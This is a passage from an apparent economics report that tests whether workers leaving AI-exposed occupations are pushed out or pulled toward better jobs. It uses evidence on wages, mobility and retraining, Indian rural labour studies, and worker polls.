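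A translator who would earn more as a teacher may stay put because they cannot afford a year of study. So even if people who leave an AI-exposed occupation gain little, those who stay could be missing out on large gains. Large gains among leavers are just as ambiguous, because they may mean that licences or expensive training stop others from leaving.

Workers who are pushed out sometimes do well. Lagakos and colleagues point to two natural experiments, in Iceland and Finland, in which people who had to move ended up substantially better off on average than people who stayed. Someone comparing only wages would have concluded that those families were drawn away.

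### Pay in the exposed occupations

The worked example depends on whether pay in the old job has fallen. For AI-exposed occupations in the United States, the raw figures suggest it has risen. According to *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025), average weekly earnings rose by $105 between December 2022 and August 2025 in the more exposed half of occupations and by about $60 in the less exposed half. The more exposed occupations paid more to begin with, so the difference is smaller in percentage terms.

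These are averages for whoever holds the jobs at the time, so they can change as workers leave or join, even if nobody gets a raise. If a firm pays eight senior staff $80,000 each and two juniors $40,000 each, average pay is $72,000. If the juniors leave and the firm does not replace them, the average rises by 11%, to $80,000. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) reports, using the American household survey, that the full-time workforce in exposed occupations became older and more educated. Such workers usually earn more, so this shift may explain part of the rise in average earnings.

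The averages therefore show no sign of a general pay cut that would inflate the wage premium, but they do not show how much of a raise, if any, went to people who stayed in their jobs. Pay could also have collapsed in particular occupations without this being visible in the averages, which do not measure any loss of job security or prospects.

If pay in an occupation did fall, leaving would probably recover only part of the loss. *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (2025) estimates this with a model of how workers move between occupations. It compares how well pay has held up in each possible destination and in the original occupation, then weights the difference by the share of workers who move there. On average, workers in the affected occupations recover about 20% of the loss from earlier automation and about 25% of the loss from AI. If AI cut an occupation's relative pay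 by 8%, moves elsewhere would make up about 2 points, averaged over those who left and those who stayed. Recovery is slightly higher for AI because cognitive skills transfer more easily between occupations. It is still low, partly because the jobs that best suit displaced workers tend to be exposed to the same technology. For automation, this clustering reduces mobility by about 35%.

### Leaving a declining occupation

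In *AI-Accelerated Occupational Decline and the Mobility Trap*, Song, Brand and colleagues (2026) looked at where American workers went, using an annual supplement to the household survey that asks people whether their current job is the same as their longest job of the previous year. Their data cover 244,262 workers from 2018 to 2024, of whom 24,151 had changed occupation. They kept only people who started in highly exposed occupations, meaning those where AI, with extra software if necessary, could speed up more than half of the tasks. They then sorted occupations into growing, stable and declining using the Bureau of Labor Statistics' ten-year projections.

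They call their finding a mobility trap. They report that workers in declining occupations are 5.2 times more likely to move to another declining occupation than to a growing one, and that almost 70% of the moves bring no gain. Both figures need explaining, and the table compares them with the results for people who left stable and growing occupations. The shares of leavers are calculated from the flows they report.

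| Outlook for the old occupation | Workers who change occupation each year | Leavers who enter a declining occupation | Leavers who enter a growing occupation | Odds of declining over growing, adjusted for size | Predicted chance of moving up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing | 9.5% | 18% | 50% | 1.9 | 31% |
| Stable | 10.1% | 23% | 29% | 3.4 | 34% |
| Declining | 10.1% | 38% | 28% | 5.2 | 41% |

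Workers are only slightly more likely to leave declining occupations than growing ones, with a difference of about six workers per thousand each year. They leave declining and stable occupations at the same rate.

The figure of 5.2 comes from a model that predicts each mover's destination after adjusting for how many people each occupation employs. For someone leaving a declining occupation, the odds of choosing another declining occupation, relative to a stable one, are 2.44, and the odds of choosing a growing occupation, relative to a stable one, are 0.47. Dividing 2.44 by 0.47 gives 5.2. Readers can easily mistake this ratio of odds ratios for a ratio of people. Of every 100 people who left a declining occupation, 38 entered another declining one and 28 entered a growing one, a ratio of 1.4. The adjustment for size makes the ratio larger because growing occupations are bigger on average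 and more numerous.

The same division gives 3.4 for people leaving stable occupations. Declining occupations therefore take in more than their share of movers from everywhere, and the ratio is about one and a half times as high for people who start in one. That difference is real, but much smaller than it looks from the 5.2 alone. Declining occupations also keep hiring. The bureau's 2020 projections, which Song and colleagues reproduce, showed the number of computer programmers falling by 10% over the decade, but also about 9,700 openings a year to replace people who changed occupation or left the workforce.

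The 70% figure applies only to people who moved from one declining occupation to another, although the published abstract reads as if it covered everyone who left. Song and colleagues counted a move as upward if the new occupation's median pay was at least 5% higher than the old one's. They then predicted the chance of an upward move in 2024 for one type of worker, a white, non-Hispanic person aged 35 to 56 with a high school diploma. That chance was 30% for moves between declining occupations, which leaves the 70% who would not move up. It was 41% for workers leaving declining occupations overall and 31% for those leaving growing ones, so most changes of occupation would not be upward on this measure.

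People who left declining occupations probably had better odds of moving up partly because they started with lower pay. Declining occupations had average median pay of about $49,800, against $71,200 for growing ones, and people near the bottom have more occupations above them to move into. Where people went also mattered. Those who went from a declining to a growing occupation had the best odds of moving up, at 43%, and those who went the other way had the worst, at 22%.

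Because the pay figure is the occupation's median, it can overstate or understate what an individual earns. A designer who earns $90,000 in an occupation with a median of $60,000, then takes a $62,000 job in one with a median of $80,000, counts as moving up although her pay fell by 31%. The measure also has the same flaw as the wage premium. If pay throughout an occupation falls from 100 to 70, its median falls too, and a worker who then leaves for an occupation at 90 appears to have gained. Larger datasets do not necessarily solve these problems. *Navigating the skill diversity frontier* (Carpanelli, Duszynski and Stephany, 2026) tracked 2.4 million American workers through their LinkedIn profiles, but it also measured pay by the national median for each person's occupation.

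The mobility study's design does not isolate the effect of AI. The bureau's projections reflect ageing, trade and older technologies as well as AI, and Song and colleagues had no low-exposure occupations for comparison, so they could not show that the pattern is specific to exposed ones. They also used only even-numbered years, so 2024 is the only survey in their data from after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

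### What leavers themselves earn

Records from a federal training programme come closer to the comparison the test requires, because they contain each worker's own pay. *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) uses records from 2012 to 2024 of people who trained under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, which pays for courses for workers who have lost their jobs or have low incomes. It compares them with similar people who received only job-search help. For workers from highly exposed occupations, the earnings gain from training rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 a quarter by 2022–2024. Most of the gain came from moving to less exposed occupations, and a smaller part from courses in skills that complement AI.

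An extra $12,000 a year is a large gain, but it is measured against people in similar trouble who did not train, so trainees may still earn less than they used to. Suppose a clerk earned $10,000 a quarter until her employer cut her hours, and $6,000 a quarter by the time she enrolled. If she earns $9,000 a quarter after the course and a matched clerk who did not train still earns $6,000, the gain from training is $3,000 a quarter, but she still earns $1,000 a quarter less than before her hours were cut.

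Hyman and colleagues chose their comparison group to account for the slump in pay that often comes before training. Labour economists call this the Ashenfelter dip, after Orley Ashenfelter, and it makes almost any programme look good if researchers compare only trainees' pay before and after. Matching trainees to workers with similar histories deals with the dip when measuring the effect of training. It is less useful for estimating what people lost, because the records begin only three quarters before enrolment, when pay may already have been falling. The August 2025 version of the study also included only people with earnings in all six quarters observed, which leaves out anyone who had not found work.

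*Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026) is less encouraging about the same programme. It draws on more than 23 million participation records from 2017 to 2023 and reports that the programme rarely moved people into work less exposed to automation. Many returned to their old field. Their wages rose, but possibly only because people had enrolled at a low point and their pay was recovering. The two studies do not directly conflict, since one measures exposure to AI and the other measures how routine a job's tasks are, and a worker can reduce one without reducing the other. The matched comparison is better evidence that training raises pay. It is unknown whether training would also raise pay for better-paid professionals, and one of the researchers behind the comparison told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that the results do not generalise beyond the mostly lower-income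 workers in the programme.

Three quarters is also a short time in a career. Using four decades of data, Goldman Sachs economists found that losing a job to earlier technologies could hurt people's earnings for most of a decade (Fortune, 2026). According to the CHRO Association, an organisation for heads of human resources, the economists followed more than 20,000 people through two long-running federal surveys and compared workers from shrinking, routine-heavy jobs with workers from steadier or growing fields. The first group took longer to find new work, and their pay fell by over 3% more when they did. Their earnings then grew more slowly over the next ten years than those of people who had never lost a job.

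This research covers only workers who were pushed out, so it cannot show what share of all leavers were pushed. It does show that, in pay records that go back far enough, these workers' pay drops when they move and then grows slowly for years. Earlier technologies may be a poor guide to AI, which affects many better-educated workers, and Fortune notes that recent graduates may be the best equipped to recover.

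### Taking less pay by choice

Some people accept lower pay to get something else they want from a job, such as shorter hours or a better boss. If a worker's pay falls from 100 to 92 but she values her new four-day week at 12, she is better off by 4, although pay records will show a loss of 8%.

In *Ranking Firms Using Revealed Preference* (2018), Isaac Sorkin used workers' moves between American employers to infer which firms they prefer. If many workers leave firm A for firm B and few go the other way, workers as a group seem to prefer B, even if A pays more. Sorkin ranked firms using all these moves, after allowing for layoffs and how hard each firm was recruiting, and compared the ranking with what the firms paid. Workers systematically moved to some lower-paying firms. He estimated that differences in job qualities other than pay account for over half of the variation in earnings that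 comes from which firm a person works for.

People have always taken pay cuts for better conditions, which is a serious problem for any test that treats a pay cut as a sign of distress. The problem is less serious if the test looks at whether the share of leavers taking a pay cut has risen, compared with earlier years or with similar occupations that AI has barely touched. If 30% of the people leaving accountancy took a pay cut in a normal year and 45% do now, it is possible but unlikely that accountants have suddenly started to want shorter hours.

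Revealed preference also needs care in a shrinking occupation, because a move shows what a worker prefers only among the options still open. A proofreader who leaves for a lower-paid library job may have wanted a quieter life or expected the proofreading to run out. If she had known for years that the library job was available on the same terms and stayed where she was, then she preferred proofreading as it used to be, and something other than the library's pay changed her mind. The proofreading work may have changed, or something in her own life may have, such as a new child or a paid-off mortgage, which pay records do not contain.

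## What happens to pay where the leavers arrive

Pay in the occupation that workers enter is a separate source of evidence about why they left their old one. It depends on everyone who works there, so one person's reasons for moving hardly affect it. Employment there grows whether workers were pushed out or drawn away, but pay moves in different directions. It falls if many people arrive because their old jobs got worse, since employers have more applicants and can fill vacancies for less. It rises if people arrive because employers there need more staff and have to offer more to attract them.

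### Extra applicants and extra vacancies

Suppose 1,000 care assistants work in a town for $20 an hour. Each extra dollar an hour would attract 50 more people to the work and lead employers to want 50 fewer assistants. The table shows what happens if 200 office workers lose their jobs and apply for care work, if care homes expand and want 200 more assistants, and if both happen at once.

| | Push only | Pull only | Equal push and pull | Push with a stronger pull |
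|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra people who want the work at $20 | 200 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Extra assistants employers want at $20 | 0 | 200 | 200 | 300 |
| New hourly pay | $18 | $22 | $20 | $21 |
| New employment | 1,100 | 1,100 | 1,200 | 1,250 |

If workers are only pushed out, pay settles at $18, where the number of people who want the work equals the number employers want to hire. Of the 1,200 people who would have worked for $20, 100 drop out. The assistants who stay lose 10% of their pay even if AI can do none of their work, and a study of office workers would miss that loss.

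When push and pull are equal, employment rises by a fifth and pay does not change. When the pull is stronger, pay rises by 5%, and a researcher who looked only at pay would conclude that care homes had drawn everyone in, although 200 of the applicants had lost their jobs. The general rule for this example is

**change in pay = (D − S) ÷ (a + b)**

D is the number of extra workers employers want at the old wage, and S is the number of extra people who want the work at that wage. For each extra dollar of pay, a is the number of workers employers no longer want, and b is the number of additional people who want the work. Whether pay rises or falls therefore shows only whether D or S is larger. The size of the change also depends on a and b. In a big city where employers would take on 350 more assistants for each dollar off the wage, 200 extra applicants would lower pay by just 50 cents.

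A researcher with good estimates of a and b could work backwards to S and D. S equals the rise in employment minus b times the rise in pay, and D equals the rise in employment plus a times the rise in pay. With the stronger pull, employment rises by 250 and pay by $1, so S is 200 and D is 300. Economists rarely know a and b for a single occupation in a single town, so they can usually work out only the direction.

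S includes school leavers, immigrants and people who have just taken a free training course, so a jump in applicants does not prove that anyone was pushed out of another job. Newcomers also tend to start on low pay, which can bring down average pay at the destination even if no existing worker takes a cut. Average pay at the origin can mislead in the opposite direction. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* attributes its rise in AI-exposed occupations to the changing mix of workers.

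### The residual sector hypothesis

In a 1986 essay, Vaidyanathan turned this reasoning into a formal test of whether rural non-farm work in India was a residual sector. He proposed two conditions, which Murty (2005) sets out and re-examines in *Rural Non-Agricultural Employment in India*. Where unemployment is higher, non-farm work should make up a larger share of rural employment, because people without enough farm work turn to it. Non-farm pay should also be lower there relative to farm pay, because those people bid it down.

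Vaidyanathan required both conditions because prosperity alone could produce the first. A rich farming district with good non-farm jobs attracts labourers from poorer districts, and some of them are unemployed for a while because they hold out for good pay. The district then has high unemployment, a large non-farm sector and high wages, without any distress.

Vaidyanathan tested the conditions on survey data for 15 large states in 1977–78. The first condition held. By Murty's calculation, the correlation between unemployment and the non-farm share was 0.90 for men and 0.60 for women. The second did not hold. The correlation between unemployment and the ratio of non-farm to farm pay was −0.26 for men and +0.09 for women, and with only 15 states, neither figure is statistically distinguishable from zero. Vaidyanathan concluded that he could not call the non-farm sector residual.

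The ratio has the same weakness as the wage premium, since it rises when farm pay falls. If a bad harvest cuts the farm wage from 100 to 70 and the people who leave bring the non-farm wage down from 120 to 90, the ratio rises from 1.20 to 1.29. It can also fall when real wages are rising. In Murty's national figures for rural men, non-farm pay fell from 135% of farm pay in 1977–78 to 109% in 1987–88, while the share of men in non-farm work rose from 20% to 26%. That looks like distress on Vaidyanathan's second condition, but real wages rose in both kinds of work over the decade, and in 1994 Vaidyanathan took this to mean that demand for labour had outrun supply. Jeemol Unni, another economist in the debate, replied that the increase had been small and had not lasted.

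### Why pay may hold up under distress

Murty collected six reasons why non-farm pay might not fall even if distress was driving people into the sector. Most apply to office workers to some extent.

Many people pushed out of farming become self-employed in small-scale production. They do not compete for jobs, so wages need not fall. The same is true of office workers who turn freelance, and a laid-off designer may need little more than a laptop to start. If many designers do this, freelance rates will fall, but data on employees' wages will not include the drop.

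A labour surplus can also lead to more casual work, and casual labourers often earn a high daily rate. Contract work in offices affects pay figures in the same way. A contractor on $45 an hour who finds 30 full weeks of work earns $54,000 in a year, while an employee on $35 an hour who works full time all year earns about $73,000. If employers replace staff with contractors, average hourly pay goes up but the workers may be worse off, so annual earnings are the better measure here.

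The third reason is public spending. In drought years the Indian government paid people to build drought defences, which supported wages in the affected districts. American office workers have no comparable programme, so this is the reason that applies least to them.

The non-farm sector is also a mixture of very different jobs, and surplus labourers cannot lower pay in skilled work that they cannot enter. This applies strongly to people leaving office jobs. A former bookkeeper cannot become a nurse or an electrician without years of training and usually a licence, so people leaving offices do not push down pay in those jobs. They crowd into jobs that need little training. Average pay across all possible destination jobs could therefore rise while pay in the accessible ones fell.

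Murty takes the fifth reason from the economist Robert Solow, who argued in 1980 that unemployed people rarely offer to do someone else's job for less, and that wages adjust slowly. Pay may also already be too low to fall further. American employers seldom cut the pay of existing staff and must pay at least the minimum wage, so an excess of applicants would show up first as smaller raises and longer job searches. There is already some sign of longer searches. Among people laid off since 2025, those from exposed occupations needed roughly an extra month to get hired again, according to Goldman Sachs research that Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*.

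The last reason is that services are hard to move from place to place. Village services face less outside competition than village manufacturing, so they can take in many people without pay falling very low. In rich countries this probably holds for care work and teaching, which people have to provide in person. It does not hold for translation or bookkeeping, which a client can buy from another continent.

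Steady pay at a destination is only weak evidence against push. A fall in pay while employment rises is much stronger evidence for push, since a drop in employers' demand there would have reduced both.

### Murty's own tests

Murty suspected that Vaidyanathan's daily measure of unemployment was too broad, because it includes people who had a job but could not find work on some days of the week. People without work for most of the year are under more pressure to accept low pay, so Murty counted only them instead. For 1977–78 the correlation between unemployment and the wage ratio became −0.44 for men and −0.73 for women. Over the next four survey rounds, up to 1999–2000, the correlation for women stayed negative and at least marginally significant. For men it was significant only in 1987–88, a year of severe drought.

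The result for men depends heavily on Kerala, where 136 in every 1,000 men in the rural labour force were out of work by this measure in 1977–78. The next highest figure was 36, in Haryana. Without Kerala, the correlation for men between unemployment and the wage ratio in Murty's state figures is about −0.2, half its original size. The correlation between unemployment and the non-farm share falls by about a quarter, from 0.93 to about 0.7.

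When Murty added other factors, such as farm output per worker and the share of people in services and manufacturing, unemployment no longer helped explain the wage ratio in almost any year. In most rounds the ratio was lower where services or manufacturing employed more people. Murty took this as a sign that people leaving the land were crowding into badly paid work there, and concluded that the first condition alone was enough to show that a sector is residual. That conclusion is too strong, because it discards the half of the test meant to separate a district in distress from a prosperous one full of migrants. Murty's argument that wages are sticky shows only that the second condition can fail in a residual sector. Several earlier Indian studies also relied on the first condition alone, so their conclusions have the same weakness.

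### Rural India, 1999 to 2012

Rural employment in India grew by 2.3% to 2.7% a year between 1999–2000 and 2004–05, after barely growing for a long time, even though farm output stagnated. Abraham (2008), in *Employment Growth in Rural India*, argued that the crisis in farming had probably caused the increase. In families living near subsistence, women and older people who would not normally look for paid work have to find some when the main earner brings home too little, and they stop when times improve.

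The makeup of the new workforce supports this account. Abraham cites an estimate that women's employment grew by 3.4% a year and men's by 1.8%. Among women aged 60 and over, the number working or looking for work rose from 174 to 199 per 1,000 in five years, a bigger increase than in the previous seventeen years. People under 25 were leaving the labour force, many of them for school. Underemployment, measured by days without work, reached 8% for men and 8.7% for women. Women had last joined the labour force in such numbers during the drought of 1987–88.

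The pay figures are inconclusive. Real wages for casual labourers kept rising, though growth slowed from 3.1% a year in the late 1990s to 2.8%. For regular employees it slowed from about 4.5% to 2%, and for women in regular jobs it almost stopped. Casual non-farm workers earned 1.47 times as much as casual farm workers at the start of the period and 1.49 times at the end. Pay growth was weak compared with the earlier trend, which fits a mixture of growing demand and more people needing work. A researcher who checked only whether employment and pay had both risen would classify this as pull. The strongest evidence for distress is the age and sex of the entrants, which a test based on pay would leave out.

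Abraham (2011), in *Agrarian Distress and Rural Non-Farm Sector Employment in India*, later compared places instead of years. A government expert group had listed 100 districts in agricultural distress, where women made up 37% of rural workers, against 30% elsewhere. Abraham modelled which people worked outside farming. In the distressed districts, moving to non-farm work was associated with push factors, while in the other districts it responded more to growth. Rural labour markets are poorly connected, so both could happen in India at the same time, and a national average of pay would have blended them. Local labour markets in the United States are better connected, but a city with many call centres and a city with many hospitals could still differ in much the same way.

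Chand, Srivastava and Singh (2017), in *Changing Structure of Rural Economy of India*, report that the number of farm workers fell by 33 million in the seven years after 2004–05, the first decline on record, while farm output grew by 4.3% a year. Income rose by 64% per cultivator and by 76% per farm labourer, about three times the earlier pace, and the departures helped to push up farm wages. Rural construction was booming and provided 74% of the new non-farm jobs, partly because it requires little schooling. Those who stayed in farming earned more as others left, as one would expect if better jobs were drawing workers away.

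At the same time, the ratio of non-farm to farm income per worker fell from 4.2 to 2.8. Under the residual sector hypothesis, a falling ratio is a sign of distress, but here the ratio fell because farm incomes rose.

Most of the people who left farming did not move to other work. Of the 33 million, 27 million were women, and only 5 million of them took up non-farm work. The other 22 million left the labour force. Schooling explains about a third of that withdrawal. Chand and colleagues point out that women also withdrew in households that did not depend on farming, which counts against some scholars' view that women who had gone to work during the farm crisis were returning home. They call it a puzzle that women in poor labouring families stopped working in the greatest numbers. Pay in a new job cannot help to explain why these 22 million women left farming, because they did not take one.

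### Using prices when wages cannot decide

Over a century or more, wages are an even less useful guide. In the model by Alvarez-Cuadrado and Poschke described earlier, push and pull both raise pay in town and country. Only the price of manufactured goods relative to food distinguishes them, because it rises when farms become more productive (push) and falls when factories do (pull).

When both improve at once, the link between prices and technology is

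**growth in relative price > farm productivity growth − industrial productivity growth**

If the relative price of manufactures falls, industrial productivity must have grown faster, and pull dominated. A large rise points clearly to push, but a small rise is ambiguous. If farm productivity grows by 2% a year and industrial productivity by 3%, the formula implies only that the relative price cannot fall by as much as 1% a year. It might even rise slightly, because people spend more of their extra income on manufactures than on food.

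The United States has long records of both prices and productivity, so the two can be compared. From 1820 to 1948 productivity grew about one percentage point a year faster outside farming than in it. From 1948 to 2002 it grew by 1.7% a year in farming and 1.4% elsewhere. The relative price of manufactures moved almost opposite to relative productivity outside farming. It fell until 1918, fluctuated until the end of the Second World War, and then rose. Most other countries have price records but lack productivity records that go back so far.

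The 2009 draft covered 13 countries and concluded that pull had mattered somewhat more on average. The version published in 2011 covers 12 industrialised countries and finds that pull dominated until 1920 and push after 1960, with pull mattering more in countries at an early stage of the shift. The method assumes that countries trade little food. The 2009 draft supports this with the fact that even the United States, the main grain exporter of the late nineteenth century, exported less than 10% of its crop.

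Researchers could try the same approach with AI. If AI made translation much cheaper relative to building work, that would suggest technology was pushing translators out. If the price of translation held steady while builders became more productive and more numerous, the cause would lie in construction. This comparison would take years of price data adjusted for changes in quality, and it would show only which sector drove the change, not whether translators ended up worse off.

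### Crowding into similar jobs

People usually move to jobs that use the skills they already have. *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* measures how similar 862 occupations are in the cognitive, manual and interpersonal skills they need. It also uses the language model GPT-4o to judge which of 19,200 tasks AI could carry out. GPT-4o classed roughly a third of them as feasible, and these were concentrated in occupations that need strong cognitive skills.

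The study estimates that about two thirds of workers' response to changes in pay depends on being able to switch to jobs with similar skills. AI affects many of those jobs too, so a fall in demand lowers pay more than it otherwise would. For every 10% that demand for an occupation falls relative to others, pay there falls by about 4% relative to others. In a scenario where AI spreads as widely by 2030 as earlier automation eventually did, workers' moves initially absorb less than a third of the shift in demand. These figures come from a model that uses past automation to estimate how readily people change occupation. Nobody has yet observed the predicted crowding in the jobs that office workers enter.

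The effect of leavers on pay in the occupations they enter would be difficult to observe. If bookkeepers become payroll clerks and payroll clerks' pay then falls, the newcomers may have bid it down, or AI may have started to do payroll. Employment helps to separate the two explanations, since extra applicants raise it and a loss of demand lowers it. If both happened, employment could stay the same while pay fell. The best place to look would be an occupation that suits former office workers and that AI has barely affected.

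The effect on pay also depends on the size of the destination occupation. If 100,000 people leave office work for an occupation that employs 200,000, they increase its workforce by half. If they go into one that employs 5 million, they add 2%, and any effect on pay would be too small to distinguish from ordinary year-to-year changes. Leavers who scatter across many large occupations could all have been pushed out without measurably changing pay anywhere.

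### New demand from AI

AI is also creating jobs, most visibly on building sites. Goldman Sachs economists estimate that employment in construction linked to data centres is 319,000 above trend since 2022, up from 212,000 in their June estimate (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). The figure is the gap between actual employment and what broader construction trends would imply, not a count of people hired to build data centres, so it depends on the trend chosen. The work ends when each building is finished, though new projects may replace it. US spending on AI hardware is $697 billion above its 2022 level.

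The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse is postponed. An AI jobs boom is here*, published in September 2026, gives a second estimate of about 320,000 more jobs than broader trends would suggest. It covers five industries at the centre of the build-out, from electrical contracting to equipment manufacturing. The two estimates are similar in size, but they overlap heavily, so adding them would double-count many jobs. The Economist also says that improvements to the power grid and other factory building account for some of the jobs.

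The Economist estimates that AI has created around one million American jobs. The Burning Glass Institute, a labour research group, reached a similar number in preliminary work. It searched career histories for jobs that would not exist without AI, and found that they make up about 1% of professional jobs. LinkedIn's narrower count of AI-specific jobs is roughly 640,000 between 2023 and 2025. The Economist also estimates that engineers, software developers, mathematicians and data scientists have gained 730,000 jobs above the professional trend since 2022, though AI is probably not responsible for all of them.

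These estimates count new positions but don't show where the people who filled them came from. Since January 2023 employment has fallen by about 15% among secretaries and administrative assistants and by about 10% among customer-service workers. A secretary's skills are far from those of an electrician or an AI engineer. A software developer's are much closer to what the new AI roles require, so the same boom could draw developers out of their old jobs and leave secretaries without better jobs to move to. Demand may also grow in some exposed occupations. The number of paralegals rose by about 11% between 2023 and 2025, against 2.5% for all jobs, possibly because cheaper legal work has brought in more clients.

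### Has anyone measured pay at the destination?

Pay is high and rising quickly in the data-centre trades. Advertised pay for installation and maintenance jobs at data centres is about 40% higher than for comparable work elsewhere, according to the job site Indeed. Official figures reported by The Economist show that average hourly earnings rose by more than 13% in electrical-equipment manufacturing and by nearly 8% among electrical contractors in the year to June 2026. Pay across the economy rose by about 3% in the year to November. Employment in these trades is also rising quickly, so employers' demand has grown faster than the supply of workers.

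Advertised pay can differ from pay received, and part of a 40% premium may compensate for remote sites, long shifts or contracts that end when the building is finished. Average hourly earnings also rise when people work more overtime at higher rates. A 13% increase is probably too large to come from overtime alone, though some of it may.

Much less is known about pay in the jobs that former clerks and customer-service workers are more likely to move into, such as those in shops, care homes, schools and delivery firms. None of the estimates above measures how workers leaving AI-exposed jobs have affected pay there. National averages would not isolate this effect, since pay in care work, for example, also depends on public budgets, minimum wages and immigration.

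A study could get closer by comparing cities. Researchers would identify the occupations that office workers in each city usually move to, then follow the pay of people who already held those jobs before 2022. Following the same people would stop low-paid newcomers from lowering the average. If the existing workers' pay fell behind in cities that had a large share of exposed office jobs, and employment in the same occupations grew faster there, extra arrivals would be the most likely explanation. The comparison would have to leave out cities with big data-centre projects, where spending by well-paid electricians could raise pay in shops and care homes and hide the effect. It would also have to account for office workers spending less after losing their jobs, which lowers the demand for shop and restaurant staff just as more people apply for the work.

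## What workers and employers say was the reason

A comparison of cities could show that newcomers held down pay in care homes, but not why they came. Rural economists have mostly tried to learn why people move by asking them, or by inferring the reason from what happened to them beforehand. The best-known figures on AI rely instead on the reasons employers give for cutting jobs.

### Hardship as a clue

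Nagler and Naudé inferred motives from circumstances in their study of rural businesses in six African countries. Using World Bank surveys of 24,551 households, they estimated how a household's chance of running a business outside farming varied with its wealth, access to credit, distance from a town and recent troubles, such as food shortages, illness in the family or a jump in prices.

If hardship pushes people into business, households that have gone hungry should run more businesses than similar households that have not. They did in Uganda but not in Malawi or Niger. The table gives the difference in each country in percentage points.

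| Country | Households running a business | Difference if the household had gone short of food | Distinguishable from chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia | 23% | +3.3 | No |
| Malawi | 17% | −2.8 | Yes |
| Niger | 62% | −7.5 | Yes |
| Nigeria | 53% | +3.2 | No |
| Tanzania | 39% | −0.6 | No |
| Uganda | 42% | +9.1 | Yes |

The results for shocks are weaker still. The model estimates the effects of four kinds of shock in six countries, and six of the 24 estimates differ from zero at the 10% level, a loose standard at which chance alone would produce two or three. In five of those six, households hit by a shock were more likely to run a business, but Ugandan households hit by a price shock were 17 percentage points less likely to do so.

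Given these results, a shock is not reliable proof of push, since hardship can also use up the money needed to start a business. The model includes whether a household ran a business but not when the business began, so a shop opened ten years before the household ran out of food counts the same as one opened afterwards.

Shocks can close businesses too. Ugandan households that had shut one commonly blamed low profits, lack of finance, or an illness or death in the family. Suppose someone falls ill in each of 100 families. In 12 of them, a relative starts selling vegetables to pay the doctor, and 12 others close a shop because the shopkeeper is ill. The number of businesses does not change, so a model like this one would show no effect, even though illness had pushed 12 families into trade.

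The evidence for pull is just as hard to interpret. Households that had borrowed were about 9 percentage points more likely to run a business in Ethiopia and 7 points more likely in Malawi, and wealthier households generally ran more businesses. Nagler and Naudé interpret the link with wealth as a sign of opportunity. But the causation could run the other way, because a successful business makes a household richer, and a shopkeeper has more reason to borrow than a farmer without a shop.

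They also found that businesses in households that had suffered a shock sold less per worker, by about 28% in Ethiopia and 34% in Malawi. They conclude from this that businesses started out of necessity perform worse. That may be true, but an illness can reduce sales directly, whatever the owner's reason for starting.

Researchers studying AI would be wrong to count everyone who left a struggling firm or a highly exposed occupation as pushed out, because some of them had better offers.

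### Asking the owners

Another group of researchers asked business owners directly, in a survey of about 2,100 rural households in 110 communes of central Vietnam. They sorted the owners by their answers into opportunity and necessity entrepreneurs, then looked at how each group varied with the number of non-farm wage jobs nearby.

The researchers tested two hypotheses. Under "recession push", people start businesses because they cannot find a wage job, so necessity businesses should be less common where such jobs are plentiful. Under "prosperity pull", wages give families savings to invest and customers to sell to, so opportunity businesses should be more common there. Better access to wage jobs made people more likely to run an opportunity business but had no effect on necessity businesses. The researchers think a lack of personal and household assets pushes necessity entrepreneurs into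 business whether or not there are jobs nearby.

The result gives some reason to trust the reasons people report. If the owners' answers had been mostly noise, the two groups would probably have responded to local jobs in the same way. The finding of no effect is less certain because there were few necessity entrepreneurs to study. Only about one person in ten in the survey area worked in a non-farm business, and the researchers put the detailed questions to only some households.

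The labels also depend on how the researchers classified each answer. Owners who said they were too old for any other work counted as necessity cases, and owners who said they enjoyed the work counted as opportunity cases. Neither answer shows whether farming had got worse or the business had become more attractive.

### Asking American workers about AI

The sociologist Jeffrey Dixon put similar questions to American workers in a poll of 1,250 employed adults, which the research firm YouGov ran between July 30 and August 4, 2026. *ChatGPT said you’d lose your jobs right now* (Dixon, 2026) reports that about 3% said they had lost a job because of AI since 2023. About 6% said they had gotten a job that did not exist before AI, and about 9% said they had received a promotion or advancement they believed was related to it. On each question, 3% to 4% were not sure.

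For a simple random sample, the usual 95% margin of error on a percentage is

**margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)**

where p is the share who said yes and n is the number of people who answered. With p at 0.03 and n at 1,250, the margin is 0.0095, or just under one percentage point. The true figure could therefore be anywhere from about 2% to 4%, and the estimate rests on around 38 people. The real uncertainty is larger, because YouGov's respondents volunteer for its panel, and the formula does not allow for ways in which volunteers differ from other workers.

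Careless answers distort estimates of rare events more than estimates of common ones. If one in 100 people who had not lost a job to AI ticked "yes" by mistake, they would make up about a third of the 3% who said yes. The same error rate would hardly matter if half the sample had said yes.

Dixon points out that the sample included only people with jobs, which leaves out some of the people AI may have hurt most. Including unemployed people would probably raise the headline figure of 3% by less than a percentage point. About 163 million Americans have jobs and about 7 million are unemployed, so even if a fifth of the unemployed had lost a job to AI, the figure would rise only to about 3.7%. People who have stopped looking for work would add to that, but nobody knows how many of them blame AI.

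The 9% and the 3% can overlap, and the benefit of a promotion does not equal the harm of a lost job, so the figures do not show that AI has helped three workers for every one it has harmed. For example, a translator who ran out of work and now labels data for an AI company would answer yes to both of the first two questions. She would be counted among the 6% with a new kind of job, even though she was pushed into it.

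### How the question changes the answer

Other polls have produced very different figures. *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (SmarterArticles, 2026), a blog post on the Dixon poll, compares it with surveys of laid-off workers by Gallup, a polling company, and ResumeGenius, a site for job seekers. Resume Now, a similar site, surveyed people about their acquaintances, according to *Long-term Fears Build* (Allwork.Space, 2026).

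| Question, in outline | Who answered | Share naming AI |
|---|---|---|
| Was AI or automation the main reason for your layoff? | Laid-off workers, Gallup | 1% |
| Have you lost a job due to AI since 2023? | Employed adults, YouGov | 3% |
| Do you know someone who lost a job to AI in the past year? | Workers, Resume Now | 20% |
| Did your employer confirm that AI or automation contributed to your layoff? | Laid-off workers, ResumeGenius | 22% |
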